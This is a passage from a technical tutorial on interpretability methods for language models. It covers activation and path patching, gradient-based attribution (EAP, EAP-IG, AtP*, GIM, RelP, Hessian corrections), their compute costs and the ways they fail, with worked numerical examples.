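With $a$ for attention outputs and $m$ for MLP outputs, the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is:

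$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)} \right)$$

Patching $h_i^{(\ell)}$ replaces this whole sum, including everything earlier layers wrote at that position. Suppose only three layers write anything relevant at the last token: layer 15 supplies 20 percent of the clean-corrupted gap, layer 20 supplies 50 percent and layer 30 supplies 30 percent. If these contributions don't affect one another, recovery is 0 up to layer 14, 0.2 from layers 15 to 19, 0.7 from layers 20 to 29 and 1.0 from layer 30 onwards. Recovery stays at its maximum after layer 30 even though those layers contribute nothing, so the increase at each layer is more informative than the recovery score itself.

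Even a jump doesn't show where the model computed something. The curve would look the same whether layer 20 computed the choice at the last token or copied a choice that the model had already made at one of the option labels.

A high patching score can reveal little about how a model reaches its answer. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) patched the residual stream between prompts that asked different questions about different passages. In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 left the answer unchanged. Patching after layer 27 made the model give the source prompt's answer with more than 80 percent probability, but by then the patch amounted to hard-coding the output. Patching the layers in between was more informative, because the model applied the source prompt's question to the other prompt's passage. This was visible only because the experiment distinguished three possible answers.

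Attention and MLP patches can reveal mechanisms that residual stream patches do not. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) examined how Llama-3.1-8B Instruct chooses between information in the prompt and what it learned in training. Residual patching indicated that the choice of which to follow was settled after layer 16. It did not show that attention in layers 13 to 16 brought this information in, or that layer 24 later suppressed an answer.

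Comparing positions helps to track the movement of information. The patch can be written as follows, where $S$ is the source prompt, $B$ is the prompt receiving the patch, and $M$ is the set of patched positions:

$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_i^{(\ell)}(S) & \text{if } i \in M \\ h_i^{(\ell)}(B) & \text{if } i \notin M \end{cases}$$

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) applies this form of patching to chosen spans of an instruction and counts how often the model's answer flips. It then fits a step function to the flip rate across layers and calls the layer where the step falls the instruction's onset. For the reasons above, this onset is better evidence of where information moves than of where the model computes with it.

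In the pair of prompts that differ only in "2" or "9", patching the residual stream at the digit should fully restore the original output in the earliest layers and have no effect in the last ones. Patching at the last token should show the reverse pattern. The information moves from the digit to the end of the prompt, perhaps through other positions, in the layers where the effect of patching falls at the digit and rises at the last token.

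*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a sequence like this in Llama on problems that add a number to a weekday, month or hour. The number reached the last token at layer 15, the starting day or month followed, and the result appeared around layer 18. The number was always in the last token's stream before the starting day arrived, so no patch of the whole stream at that position could isolate the starting day.

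If $M$ contains every position, the experiment is uninformative. Later layers read only from the stream, so replacing it everywhere makes the model behave exactly as if it had received the other prompt. Recovery is therefore 1 at every layer when the prompts have equal length. If the lengths differ, the researcher has to map positions between the prompts, and the swap is only approximate.

Patching only the differing digit before the first layer also completely swaps one prompt for the other. Patching some early outputs nearly does the same. Zhang and Nanda, for example, dismiss the large effects in the first few layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP strongly affects GPT-2's output on any task. Rios-Sialer and colleagues avoided this problem by patching the residual stream only at the last token before the model's choice.

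### Path patching

Ordinary patching lets a change spread to every later part. Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly, and head B reads A's output and adds another 2. Corrupting A removes all 3, and corrupting B removes 2. A researcher who saw only these two results couldn't tell how much of A's effect runs through B, since B could be getting its information elsewhere.

Path patching separates the routes in two stages:

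1. Run the clean prompt with A's output corrupted. Hold the other heads at their clean values, let B recompute, and store B's new output.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A left clean, but replace B's output with the stored one. Let everything after B respond, and read the metric.

In this example, the second run lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, so the route through B contributes 2 and the direct route contributes 1. If the researcher didn't hold the other heads fixed in the first stage, B's stored output would also include changes that reached it through those heads.

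Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from links between particular heads, which Wang and colleagues had traced, to any set of routes from input to output. The extended version gives each route its own copy of the input. For a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a residual stream, the output becomes:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

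These are the four routes of the two-layer toy model described earlier. With the same prompt in all four slots, the formula gives the ordinary output. Putting the corrupted prompt in $x_3$ alone changes only the route that passes through both layers. To test a claim about which routes matter, a researcher corrupts every route the claim leaves out and checks how much the output changes.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on a well-known explanation of induction, in which a model that has already seen "Nathan" completes a later "N" with "athan". In this explanation, a first-layer head records which token came before each position, and a second-layer induction head uses that record to find the right continuation. In a small model with two attention layers, the routes in the explanation accounted for 28.2 percent of what the two induction heads did. Adding routes through other first-layer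 heads raised this to 48.6 percent. Allowing matches of up to three tokens then raised it to 55.2 percent, and including one head's more general tendency to repeat earlier tokens raised it to 73.5 percent. Every version included the same two induction heads, so a list of important heads would not have shown what the original explanation left out.

The test measures whether the chosen routes are enough to produce the behavior, but its result can still be misleading when parts of the model are redundant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a model that decides by majority vote among identical parts. Any majority of those parts would pass the test perfectly, even though the remaining parts do the same thing.

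### What a full sweep costs

Every patch needs its own run of the model. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 32 query heads for each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, or 1,152 heads in total. Patching each head over 100 prompt pairs takes 115,200 runs in one direction (denoising or noising), plus 200 runs to record the clean and corrupted results. Patching in both directions takes 230,600 runs, including those 200.

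The number of runs, and so the time needed, rises quickly with finer detail. The table shows the number of patched runs in one direction for 100 pairs of 34-token prompts. The times assume ten runs per second, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| What the researcher patches | Number of parts | Patched runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer's attention and MLP output, at all positions together | 72 | 7,200 | 12 minutes |
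| Each head, at all positions together | 1,152 | 115,200 | 3.2 hours |
| Each head at each position | 39,168 | 3,916,800 | 4.5 days |
| Each link from a head to one in a later layer | 645,120 | 64,512,000 | 75 days |

The last row counts only the second stage of path patching. It also counts each link once, although a head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values separately. In Qwen3-4B, four query heads share each key and value head, so there are only 288 sets of keys and 288 sets of values to patch.

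Researchers can save some of this work by starting each run at the patched layer and reusing the unpatched run's activations for the earlier layers, which the patch doesn't change. For a sweep across all layers, this saves roughly half the computation. A coarse-to-fine search saves more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first swept whole components across all 36 layers, then examined token positions only in the most important layers, with the option of testing only every fifth or tenth token. However, a coarse sweep can miss a layer whose heads have effects that cancel out.

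For the same 100 pairs, attribution patching needs only 200 forward passes and 100 backward passes to estimate the effects of all 1,152 heads.

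## Gradient attribution: scoring every part at once

Attribution patching replaces those thousands of patched runs with a straight-line estimate. Suppose a head's output were a single number. If a researcher varied that number while keeping the corrupted prompt fixed, the logit difference would trace a curve. Activation patching measures the curve's height at the head's clean value, while attribution patching estimates that height by measuring the slope at the corrupted value and assuming it stays constant up to the clean value.

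### From one patch to a slope

Real activations are vectors, so the slope becomes a gradient, which lists how fast the logit difference $y$ changes with each coordinate of the activation $a$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupted activation gives:

$$y(x_{\text{corr}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{clean}})) \approx y(x_{\text{corr}}) + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^\top \nabla_a y(x_{\text{corr}})$$

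Subtracting $y(x_{\text{corr}})$ from both sides leaves the denoising effect on the left and its estimate on the right:

$$\text{score}(a) = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})^\top \nabla_a y(x_{\text{corr}})$$

For example, if patching would change a two-number activation from (1, 0) to (3, −1) and the gradient is (0.2, −0.5), the score is 2 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.9. To estimate the noising effect, the researcher uses the same difference in activations but takes the gradient in the clean run.

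One backward pass covers every node because backpropagation applies the chain rule one layer at a time from the output to the first layer, computing the gradient at every activation along the way. Attribution patching stores these gradients, which training uses to update the weights. The two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations, and the rest is subtraction, multiplication and addition. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Scoring every node in one direction therefore takes about as much compute as four forward passes, however finely the researcher divides the model.

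Because the estimate is linear, scores within a layer add up. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers don't add up. In the path patching example, head A scores 3 and head B scores 2, but corrupting both removes only 3, because A's score already includes the route through B.

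Scores for the cumulative residual stream overlap in the same way. In the gradient analysis by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, these scores were about ten times larger than those for attention and MLP outputs. It makes sense to rank the two groups separately.

As in activation patching, a node with identical activations in both runs scores zero. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence on the prompt pair by dropping the corrupted prompt. It finds directions that the model's gradients share across paraphrases of a task, then ranks heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On 12 tasks in two small models, this method did about as well as edge attribution patching or better. But it measures how involved a part is in the task as a whole, so finding which parts respond to a delay still requires two prompts with different delays.

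### Scoring edges

Syed and colleagues applied the same estimate to edges, in a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the noising estimate is:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (u_{\text{clean}} - u_{\text{corr}})^\top \nabla_{\text{in}(v)}\, y(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\text{in}(v)$ is the input to $v$, the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes. A small addition to that sum has the same effect whichever node it comes from, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges but only 445 separate inputs: a query, key and value input for each of 144 heads, one for each of 12 MLPs, and the final output. A single backward pass computes all 445 gradients, and each edge then needs only one dot product, so scoring every edge takes far less computation than path patching.

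Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier method that removes edges one at a time. They used three tasks whose circuits researchers had already mapped by hand: the Mary and John sentences, comparing years, and completing Python documentation. EAP recovered the known circuits best on two of the tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

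EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. The divergence is zero before any patch and is never negative, so its gradient at that point is zero and every edge scores zero. The comparison also measured only agreement with circuits found by hand, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect.

### Working one function through

An estimate based on a single slope can be badly wrong when the curve bends. Let the metric be $y = 1 - e^{-a}$, with $a = 4$ in the clean run and $a = 0$ in the corrupted run. This curve rises steeply near zero and then flattens, much as a probability does when it approaches 1.

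Noising moves $a$ from 4 to 0, which changes the metric from 0.982 to 0, a true change of −0.982. The gradient is $e^{-a}$, or about 0.0183 at $a = 4$, so the predicted change is 0.0183 × (−4), or about −0.073. Gradient attribution therefore makes the node look almost irrelevant, even though it accounts for the entire metric.

Denoising moves $a$ from 0 to 4. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the predicted change is 4, but the true change is 0.982. The estimate now overstates the same node's importance by a factor of about four.

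Both predictions rely on the slope at one end of the path. A better estimate divides the path from 0 to 4 into five equal steps and takes the gradient at the midpoint of each:

| $a$ | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.670 | 0.301 | 0.135 | 0.061 | 0.027 |

The average gradient is 0.239. Multiplying by the distance of 4 gives 0.956, which is within 3 percent of the true change. With more steps the estimate approaches the exact answer, because the change along a path equals the integral of the slope:

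$$y(a_1) - y(a_0) = (a_1 - a_0)\int_0^1 y'\big(a_0 + \alpha(a_1 - a_0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used this idea in 2017 to score the inputs of a neural network, and named it integrated gradients.

### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, scores an edge as:

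$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \frac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of node $u$ in those two runs, and $z_v$ is the input to node $v$. $L$ is a loss, which can be the metric multiplied by −1, and $m$ is the number of steps. With five steps, the model first runs on embeddings that are 80 percent corrupted and 20 percent clean, then on a 60–40 blend, and so on until the embeddings are fully clean. To score a node instead of an edge, the researcher takes the gradient with respect to the node's output. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, because the gradient is generally not zero at the blended inputs.

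EAP-IG needs one forward and one backward pass per step. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe it as scoring every head and MLP in a single backward pass, which is true only of plain attribution patching. The confusion may arise because each backward pass covers the whole model. With one step ($m = 1$), the formula reduces to ordinary EAP, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that the code of a widely used benchmark takes the gradients for one-step EAP-IG and EAP at different inputs.

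The formula evaluates each gradient at the end of a step. In the example above, these points are $a$ = 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4, which give an estimate of 0.641. Cheng and colleagues used midpoints instead, which is more accurate and takes no extra computation. Going from five steps to ten cuts the midpoint estimate's error to about a quarter, but the endpoint estimate's error only to about half.

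In practice, a few steps seem to be enough. Hanna and colleagues tried up to 50 steps on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Two steps produced a poor circuit for comparing years, but every larger number worked about equally well, and they chose five. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended 20 to 300. Hanna and colleagues suggest that fewer steps are enough here because a clean and a corrupted prompt are closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline, and because finding a good circuit may not require accurate scores.

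Some evidence supports that second idea. Averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts gives 2.04 in the example, twice the true change, yet EAP-IG clearly beat this average on only one of six tasks. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects, always higher than plain EAP's. EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying roughly the top 50 edges, but its errors were not consistently smaller and it ranked the full set less accurately.

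### Blending inputs or activations

EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, so every node in the model changes at once. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps the prompt fixed and moves one node's activation from its clean value to its corrupted value, averaging the gradient at ten points. As the number of steps grows, this estimate approaches the real effect of patching that single node, while the estimate from blending the inputs does not.

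The AND and OR gates from the previous section show the difference. Suppose two heads output $a$ and $b$, which are both 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The AND gate is $y = ab$, and the OR gate is $y = a + b - ab$. The table shows the scores for the first head, assuming both outputs change in proportion to the blend.

| Metric | Real denoising effect | Real noising effect | Score from blended inputs |
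|---|---|---|---|
| AND: $ab$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR: $a + b - ab$ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal sum: $(a + b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the AND case, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path and averages 0.5. Blending the inputs therefore gives the same score in all three cases, even though comparing noising with denoising would tell them apart. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) points out more generally that moving all the nodes together mixes interactions between them into each score. Moving only $a$ would give the correct answer for both noising and denoising.

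So a score estimates the effect of a particular intervention, and the integration path has to match that intervention. *FlyHack* (2026) tested this in a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections, by intervening on every connection and comparing the effects with gradient scores. In one setting, the intervention replaced connection strengths with held-out values. Agreement was only 0.122 when the integrated gradients started from zero, and rose to 0.565 when the path ended at the same held-out values. In another setting it rose from 0.007 to 0.385.

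Matching the path to a single-node patch takes a lot of compute, because the model needs separate runs for each node or group of nodes. According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the compute needed grows with the number of steps when blending inputs, and with the number of steps times the number of layers when blending activations. The table applies this to one prompt pair and the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-4B, using five steps and counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

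| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1,154 | 0 | 1,154 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| Blending activations, one layer at a time | 182 | 180 | 542 |
| Blending activations, one head at a time | 5,762 | 5,760 | 17,282 |

Blending activations one head at a time takes 15 times as much computation as patching the heads, so there is little reason to do it except to check other approximations. Blending a whole layer at once takes less computation, but all its heads then move together and their interactions affect the scores. Layer-by-layer blending makes most sense for very small nodes, such as the thousands of learned features Marks and colleagues used it for, which would have been impractical to patch individually. For heads and MLPs, blending the inputs is usually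 the better choice. Hanna and colleagues found that it worked about as well as blending activations, which is slower, across their six tasks.

### What the sign means

When the metric is the later option's logit minus the sooner option's, a positive denoising score means that restoring the clean activation should push the model towards the later reward, and a negative score means it should push the model towards the sooner one.

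Other conventions reverse this. Syed and colleagues measure the change caused by corrupting an edge, so helpful edges get negative scores. In the Mary and John task, scores were mostly negative for edges from heads that copy the right name and mostly positive for edges from heads that work against it. Hanna and colleagues also multiply the metric by −1, which flips the signs back. Before interpreting any scores, a researcher should check the convention on a part whose role is already known.

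Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute value of their scores, so that the circuit keeps parts that oppose the answer as well as parts that support it.

A negative score is still only an estimate. In Qwen3-4B, attention outputs had denoising scores of about 55 to 65 in layers 20 to 24 and about −37 in layer 25. Layer 25 could be counteracting the others, or the slope could give the wrong sign for the effect of a change as large as a full patch. Rios-Sialer and colleagues declined to interpret the negative score causally from the gradient alone, which seems right.

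### What averaging can hide

Researchers usually average scores over many prompts. If a head scores +2 on half of them and −2 on the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing.

Sometimes this cancellation is useful. In a counterbalanced set of prompts, a head that always pushes the model towards the label A will push it towards the later reward in half of them and the sooner reward in the rest, so its scores should cancel. But a head might also push the model towards later rewards when the rewards are in dollars and sooner rewards when they are in days of holiday, and the average would hide this real effect of timing too. Averaging absolute scores would preserve the effect, but the label head's scores would no longer cancel and random noise would produce positive scores. It is safer to report both averages and to score each type of prompt separately.

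Adding up scores across positions can have the same result. A head that scores +1.5 at the delay and −1.5 at the last token totals zero. That is a fair estimate of the effect of patching both positions together, but it doesn't show that the head matters at each one. Marks and colleagues kept positions separate when their prompts followed a template. For ordinary text, where the tenth word of one passage doesn't correspond to the tenth word of another, they summed over positions before averaging.

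A model may use several mechanisms on a prompt set that looks uniform. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) split two-number addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number, and scored the edges of Gemma 2 2B on each subtask. The edge rankings fell into about five families. For instance, problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number belonged to different families, so scores averaged over all addition problems might not describe any family well.

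The risk is greater with smaller nodes. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to find the top 10 percent of nodes for each prompt, across six tasks and five models. Among heads and MLPs, the nodes that appeared for at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's list, compared with only 3.9 percent among individual neurons. An averaged ranking of neurons may therefore miss most of the neurons that matter on any particular prompt.

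### Raw logits and logit differences

The choice of metric can completely reverse a ranking. Because gradients are additive, a node's score for the logit difference equals its score for the later option's logit minus its score for the sooner option's. Here are three invented heads:

| Head | Score for the later logit | Score for the sooner logit | Score for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
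| Q | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| R | +0.5 | −2.0 | +2.5 |

Head P ranks first when heads are scored on the "later" logit but last when they are scored on the logit difference, because it raises both labels' logits equally. Head R has the most influence on the choice between the labels, mainly because it lowers the "sooner" logit. Scoring the two logits separately takes a second backward pass, but it shows whether each head raises or lowers each logit, and subtracting one score from the other gives the logit-difference score.

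When Rios-Sialer and colleagues scored the two options this way, the highest scores for the short-term option were concentrated around layer 24, and those for the long-term option around layer 22. The two lists of top nodes overlapped little when short and more as they grew longer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues see this as evidence of shared machinery with some specialised parts. They may be right, but any two rankings of the same nodes overlap more as the lists get longer, and overlap completely once they include every node. A comparison with randomly ordered lists would make the evidence stronger.

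### Estimates without interventions

A high score from attribution patching or EAP-IG is an untested prediction about the effect of changing a node's activation. Attribution patching estimates that effect without making the change. EAP-IG runs the model on altered inputs, but it never replaces one node while leaving the rest of the run intact.

Nanda considers gradient attribution badly suited to studying how parts work together, because it estimates each node's effect with everything else held fixed.

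The scores also don't determine how many nodes to keep. On prompts without explicit time words, no single node in Qwen3-4B had more than about 1 percent of the total attribution, and there was no obvious gap in the distribution to use as a cutoff. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the scores only to narrow the search and relied on activation patching for their causal claims.

Nanda considers false negatives more serious than false positives when the scores are used to choose which nodes to patch. Patching will show that a wrongly chosen node is unimportant, but researchers may never test an important node whose score is near zero.

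## Where gradient scores go wrong and how to correct them

Gradient scores fail in several known ways. The causes differ, so a repair for one failure often does nothing for another.

### Saturated attention

When a head puts almost all its attention on one position, a small change to its query or keys barely changes the attention weights. The gradient at the query or key is then close to zero, even if a full patch would shift the attention to another position.

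Suppose an attention head attends to two positions, and the first has an attention score 6 higher than the second. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.998. Patching the first position's key changes the score difference from 6 to −2, and the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. But the slope of the weight at the starting point is 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate for a score change of −8 is −0.020, about 2 percent of the real change.

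Kramár and colleagues saw this pattern in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model. Many of the nodes that attribution patching ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Their repair computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{patched}} - w_k\right)\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_k}$$

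Here $w_k$ is the head's attention weight on position $k$. In the example, this correction recovers the full −0.878 before any approximation begins. Applying it to every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes. In the Pythia-12B test, it accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives.

### Effects that cancel

A part of the model can push the answer one way directly and the other way through later layers. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +5.0 and its indirect effect is −4.6, for a total of +0.4. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 9 percent, the two almost cancel and the neuron scores about zero.

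To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. They call this GradDrop. In a model with $L$ layers, a node's new score on a prompt pair is:

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\text{score}_\ell\right|$$

where $\text{score}_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. If the neuron's whole indirect effect runs through one layer of a 36-layer model, blocking that layer exposes the direct effect of 5.0, and the average becomes 5.0/35, or 0.14. That is still well below 0.4, but it lifts the neuron above those that do nothing.

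Kramár and colleagues checked the explanation on three neurons that GradDrop had recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, while the median ratio among nodes with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The two repairs together make up AtP*. For Qwen3-4B, GradDrop adds 36 backward passes, which raises the compute per prompt pair from 4 forward passes to roughly 78. That is still far less than 1,152 patched runs require. A bigger drawback for studying dispositions is that GradDrop averages absolute values, so the result no longer shows which option a part favours.

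*When Attribution Patching Lies* later compared correction methods on Pythia-410M. AtP* cut the error from 4.4 to 2.9 percent on attention heads, but only from 35.2 to 33.8 percent on MLP neurons. These figures come from a reimplementation whose description of GradDrop doesn't match the original, so they are a rough guide at best.

### Softmax redistribution

Sometimes the gradient is small because either of two positions can replace the other without changing the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing the first position's attention score shifts its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The same happens if the second is removed instead,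 and the output changes only if both are removed.

The gradient on the attention score $a_j$ shows why:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k), \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial y}{\partial w_k}$$

If every position with substantial weight has the same $g$, the differences vanish and so does the gradient.

This is an OR gate inside a single head, and exact patching of one score doesn't reveal it either. The gradient correctly estimates the effect of a single patch, but a researcher who treats that effect as a measure of the position's importance will overlook both positions.

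Edin and colleagues' method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), tries to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together. It alters the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights. With attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and the values above, the formula gives a gradient of 0.0017 for the first position. At a temperature of 5 it gives 0.066, before a constant rescaling.
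- It holds the scale of each layer normalisation fixed, so that a part gets no discount for the way its removal would amplify the others.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

In Edin and colleagues' example, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero changes the product by 180, but the gradient predicts a change of 360 because it counts the input once through the query and once through the key. Halving the gradient corrects this exactly. If the patch instead changes the input from 3 to 2, the product falls to 80, a change of 100. The ordinary gradient predicts 120 and the halved one predicts 60, so halving makes a fairly good estimate worse.

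That may help explain why GIM's results depend so much on the test. On the MIB benchmark, which scores whole circuits, GIM was the best method on most tasks by one measure and about level with EAP-IG by the other. But *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared scores with exact patches of single heads and found GIM significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For the five most important heads on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7 percent, against 18.1 percent for attribution patching. I would expect something like this from a method that estimates joint effects. These results make GIM a reasonable choice for assembling a circuit but a poor one for predicting what a single patch will do.

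### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The backward pass treats the scale of each layer normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor in each neuron's activation function as constants. Like GIM, the method halves the signal at multiplicative gates. It needs no more compute than attribution patching.

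For a neuron, this replaces the tangent at the current activation with a straight line from that activation to the origin. The line is exact if the patch takes the neuron to zero, and it is less affected than the tangent by local flat or steep regions.

RelP can be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both with exact patching on 100 Mary and John prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also improved residual-stream scores a lot, but it improved attention-output scores less. One likely reason is that RelP holds attention weights constant, which hides any effect a head has by changing where later heads attend. The Mary and John circuit depends on several such heads. RelP therefore looks most useful for MLPs, and exact patching is better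 for heads suspected of redirecting attention.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

*When Attribution Patching Lies* treats the error more generally. Let $\delta$ be the change in a part's activation and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. The true effect minus the gradient estimate is:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{L_3}{6}\,\|\delta\|^3$$

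The quadratic term captures how the slope initially changes as the patch moves the activation. The remainder $\Phi$ covers everything else, and $L_3$ bounds how fast the curvature can change along the way. For small patches, the quadratic term dominates the remainder.

Dividing its size by the gradient estimate $\hat\Delta$ gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

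A value near 0 means the estimate is probably sound, and a value near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. Despite the score's name, a higher value means a less reliable estimate.

Computing $H$ in full would be hopeless for a large model, but the formula needs only the product $H\delta$. Software can get this Hessian-vector product (HVP) by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiating the result again. Adding the quadratic term to the original estimate gives the corrected score:

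$$\hat\Delta_{\text{HVP}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

For the earlier metric $y = 1 - e^{-a}$, the reliability score correctly flags a bad gradient estimate, but the correction makes the estimate worse. Moving $a$ from 0 to 4 gives a gradient estimate of 4. The second derivative at 0 is −1, so $\delta^\top H\delta$ is −16 and the reliability score is 16/(2 × 4) = 2, which flags the estimate. The correction then subtracts 8 and gives −4. The true change is 0.98, so the corrected estimate is further off than the original and has the wrong sign.

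The multi-step version avoids this by splitting the patch into $K$ equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

| | Moving $a$ from 0 to 4 | Moving $a$ from 4 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.982 | −0.982 |
| Gradient estimate | 4.000 | −0.073 |
| Reliability score | 2 | 2 |
| One correction step | −4.000 | −0.220 |
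| Five steps | 0.856 | −0.897 |
| Ten steps | 0.953 | −0.958 |

The reliability score is 2 in both directions, but the actual error is 0.75 times the estimate in one and 12.4 times the estimate in the other. The score is therefore useful as a warning, but it doesn't measure the size of the error.

Five steps take ten backward passes here. The five midpoint gradients in the previous section gave 0.956 with half as many, so second derivatives are not always worth the extra computation. On nine real tasks, with equal computation, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients along each head's own path tied on seven, and the correction did better on two.

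### Is the problem local or downstream?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that most of the error comes from the network after the patched part. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting scores with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 percent.

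This is good evidence against that local correction, but it doesn't show that local curvature is harmless. The formula tested, $\frac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, where $f$ is the activation function and $z$ its input, leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric, which varies between neurons. The paper's other results also suggest that the local contribution is large. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 percent when the patch replaced a neuron's input and 4.3 percent when it replaced the neuron's output, and only the activation function separates the two. For MLP neurons, a researcher can therefore avoid much of the error without extra computation by scoring the output. The downstream explanation is more convincing for attention heads, whose outputs go directly into the residual stream.

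### Screen, flag, fix

The paper recommends scoring every part with attribution patching, then correcting only those with a high reliability score. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, correcting only the parts above a threshold of 0.1 captured 97 percent of the benefit of correcting every part, using 28 percent of the compute.

The correction can help recover important heads that attribution patching underestimates, such as head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names. Exact patching measures its effect as 0.765 and ranks it 7th of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. That rank is high enough for a shortlist, though the estimate is still only about half the true effect.

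Many flags are false alarms. Among 3,600 measurements in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were off by that much. Excluding the quarter of parts with the smallest effects, which matter least, made the flag much more accurate.

The table gives the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Integrated gradients used ten steps per head.

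| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
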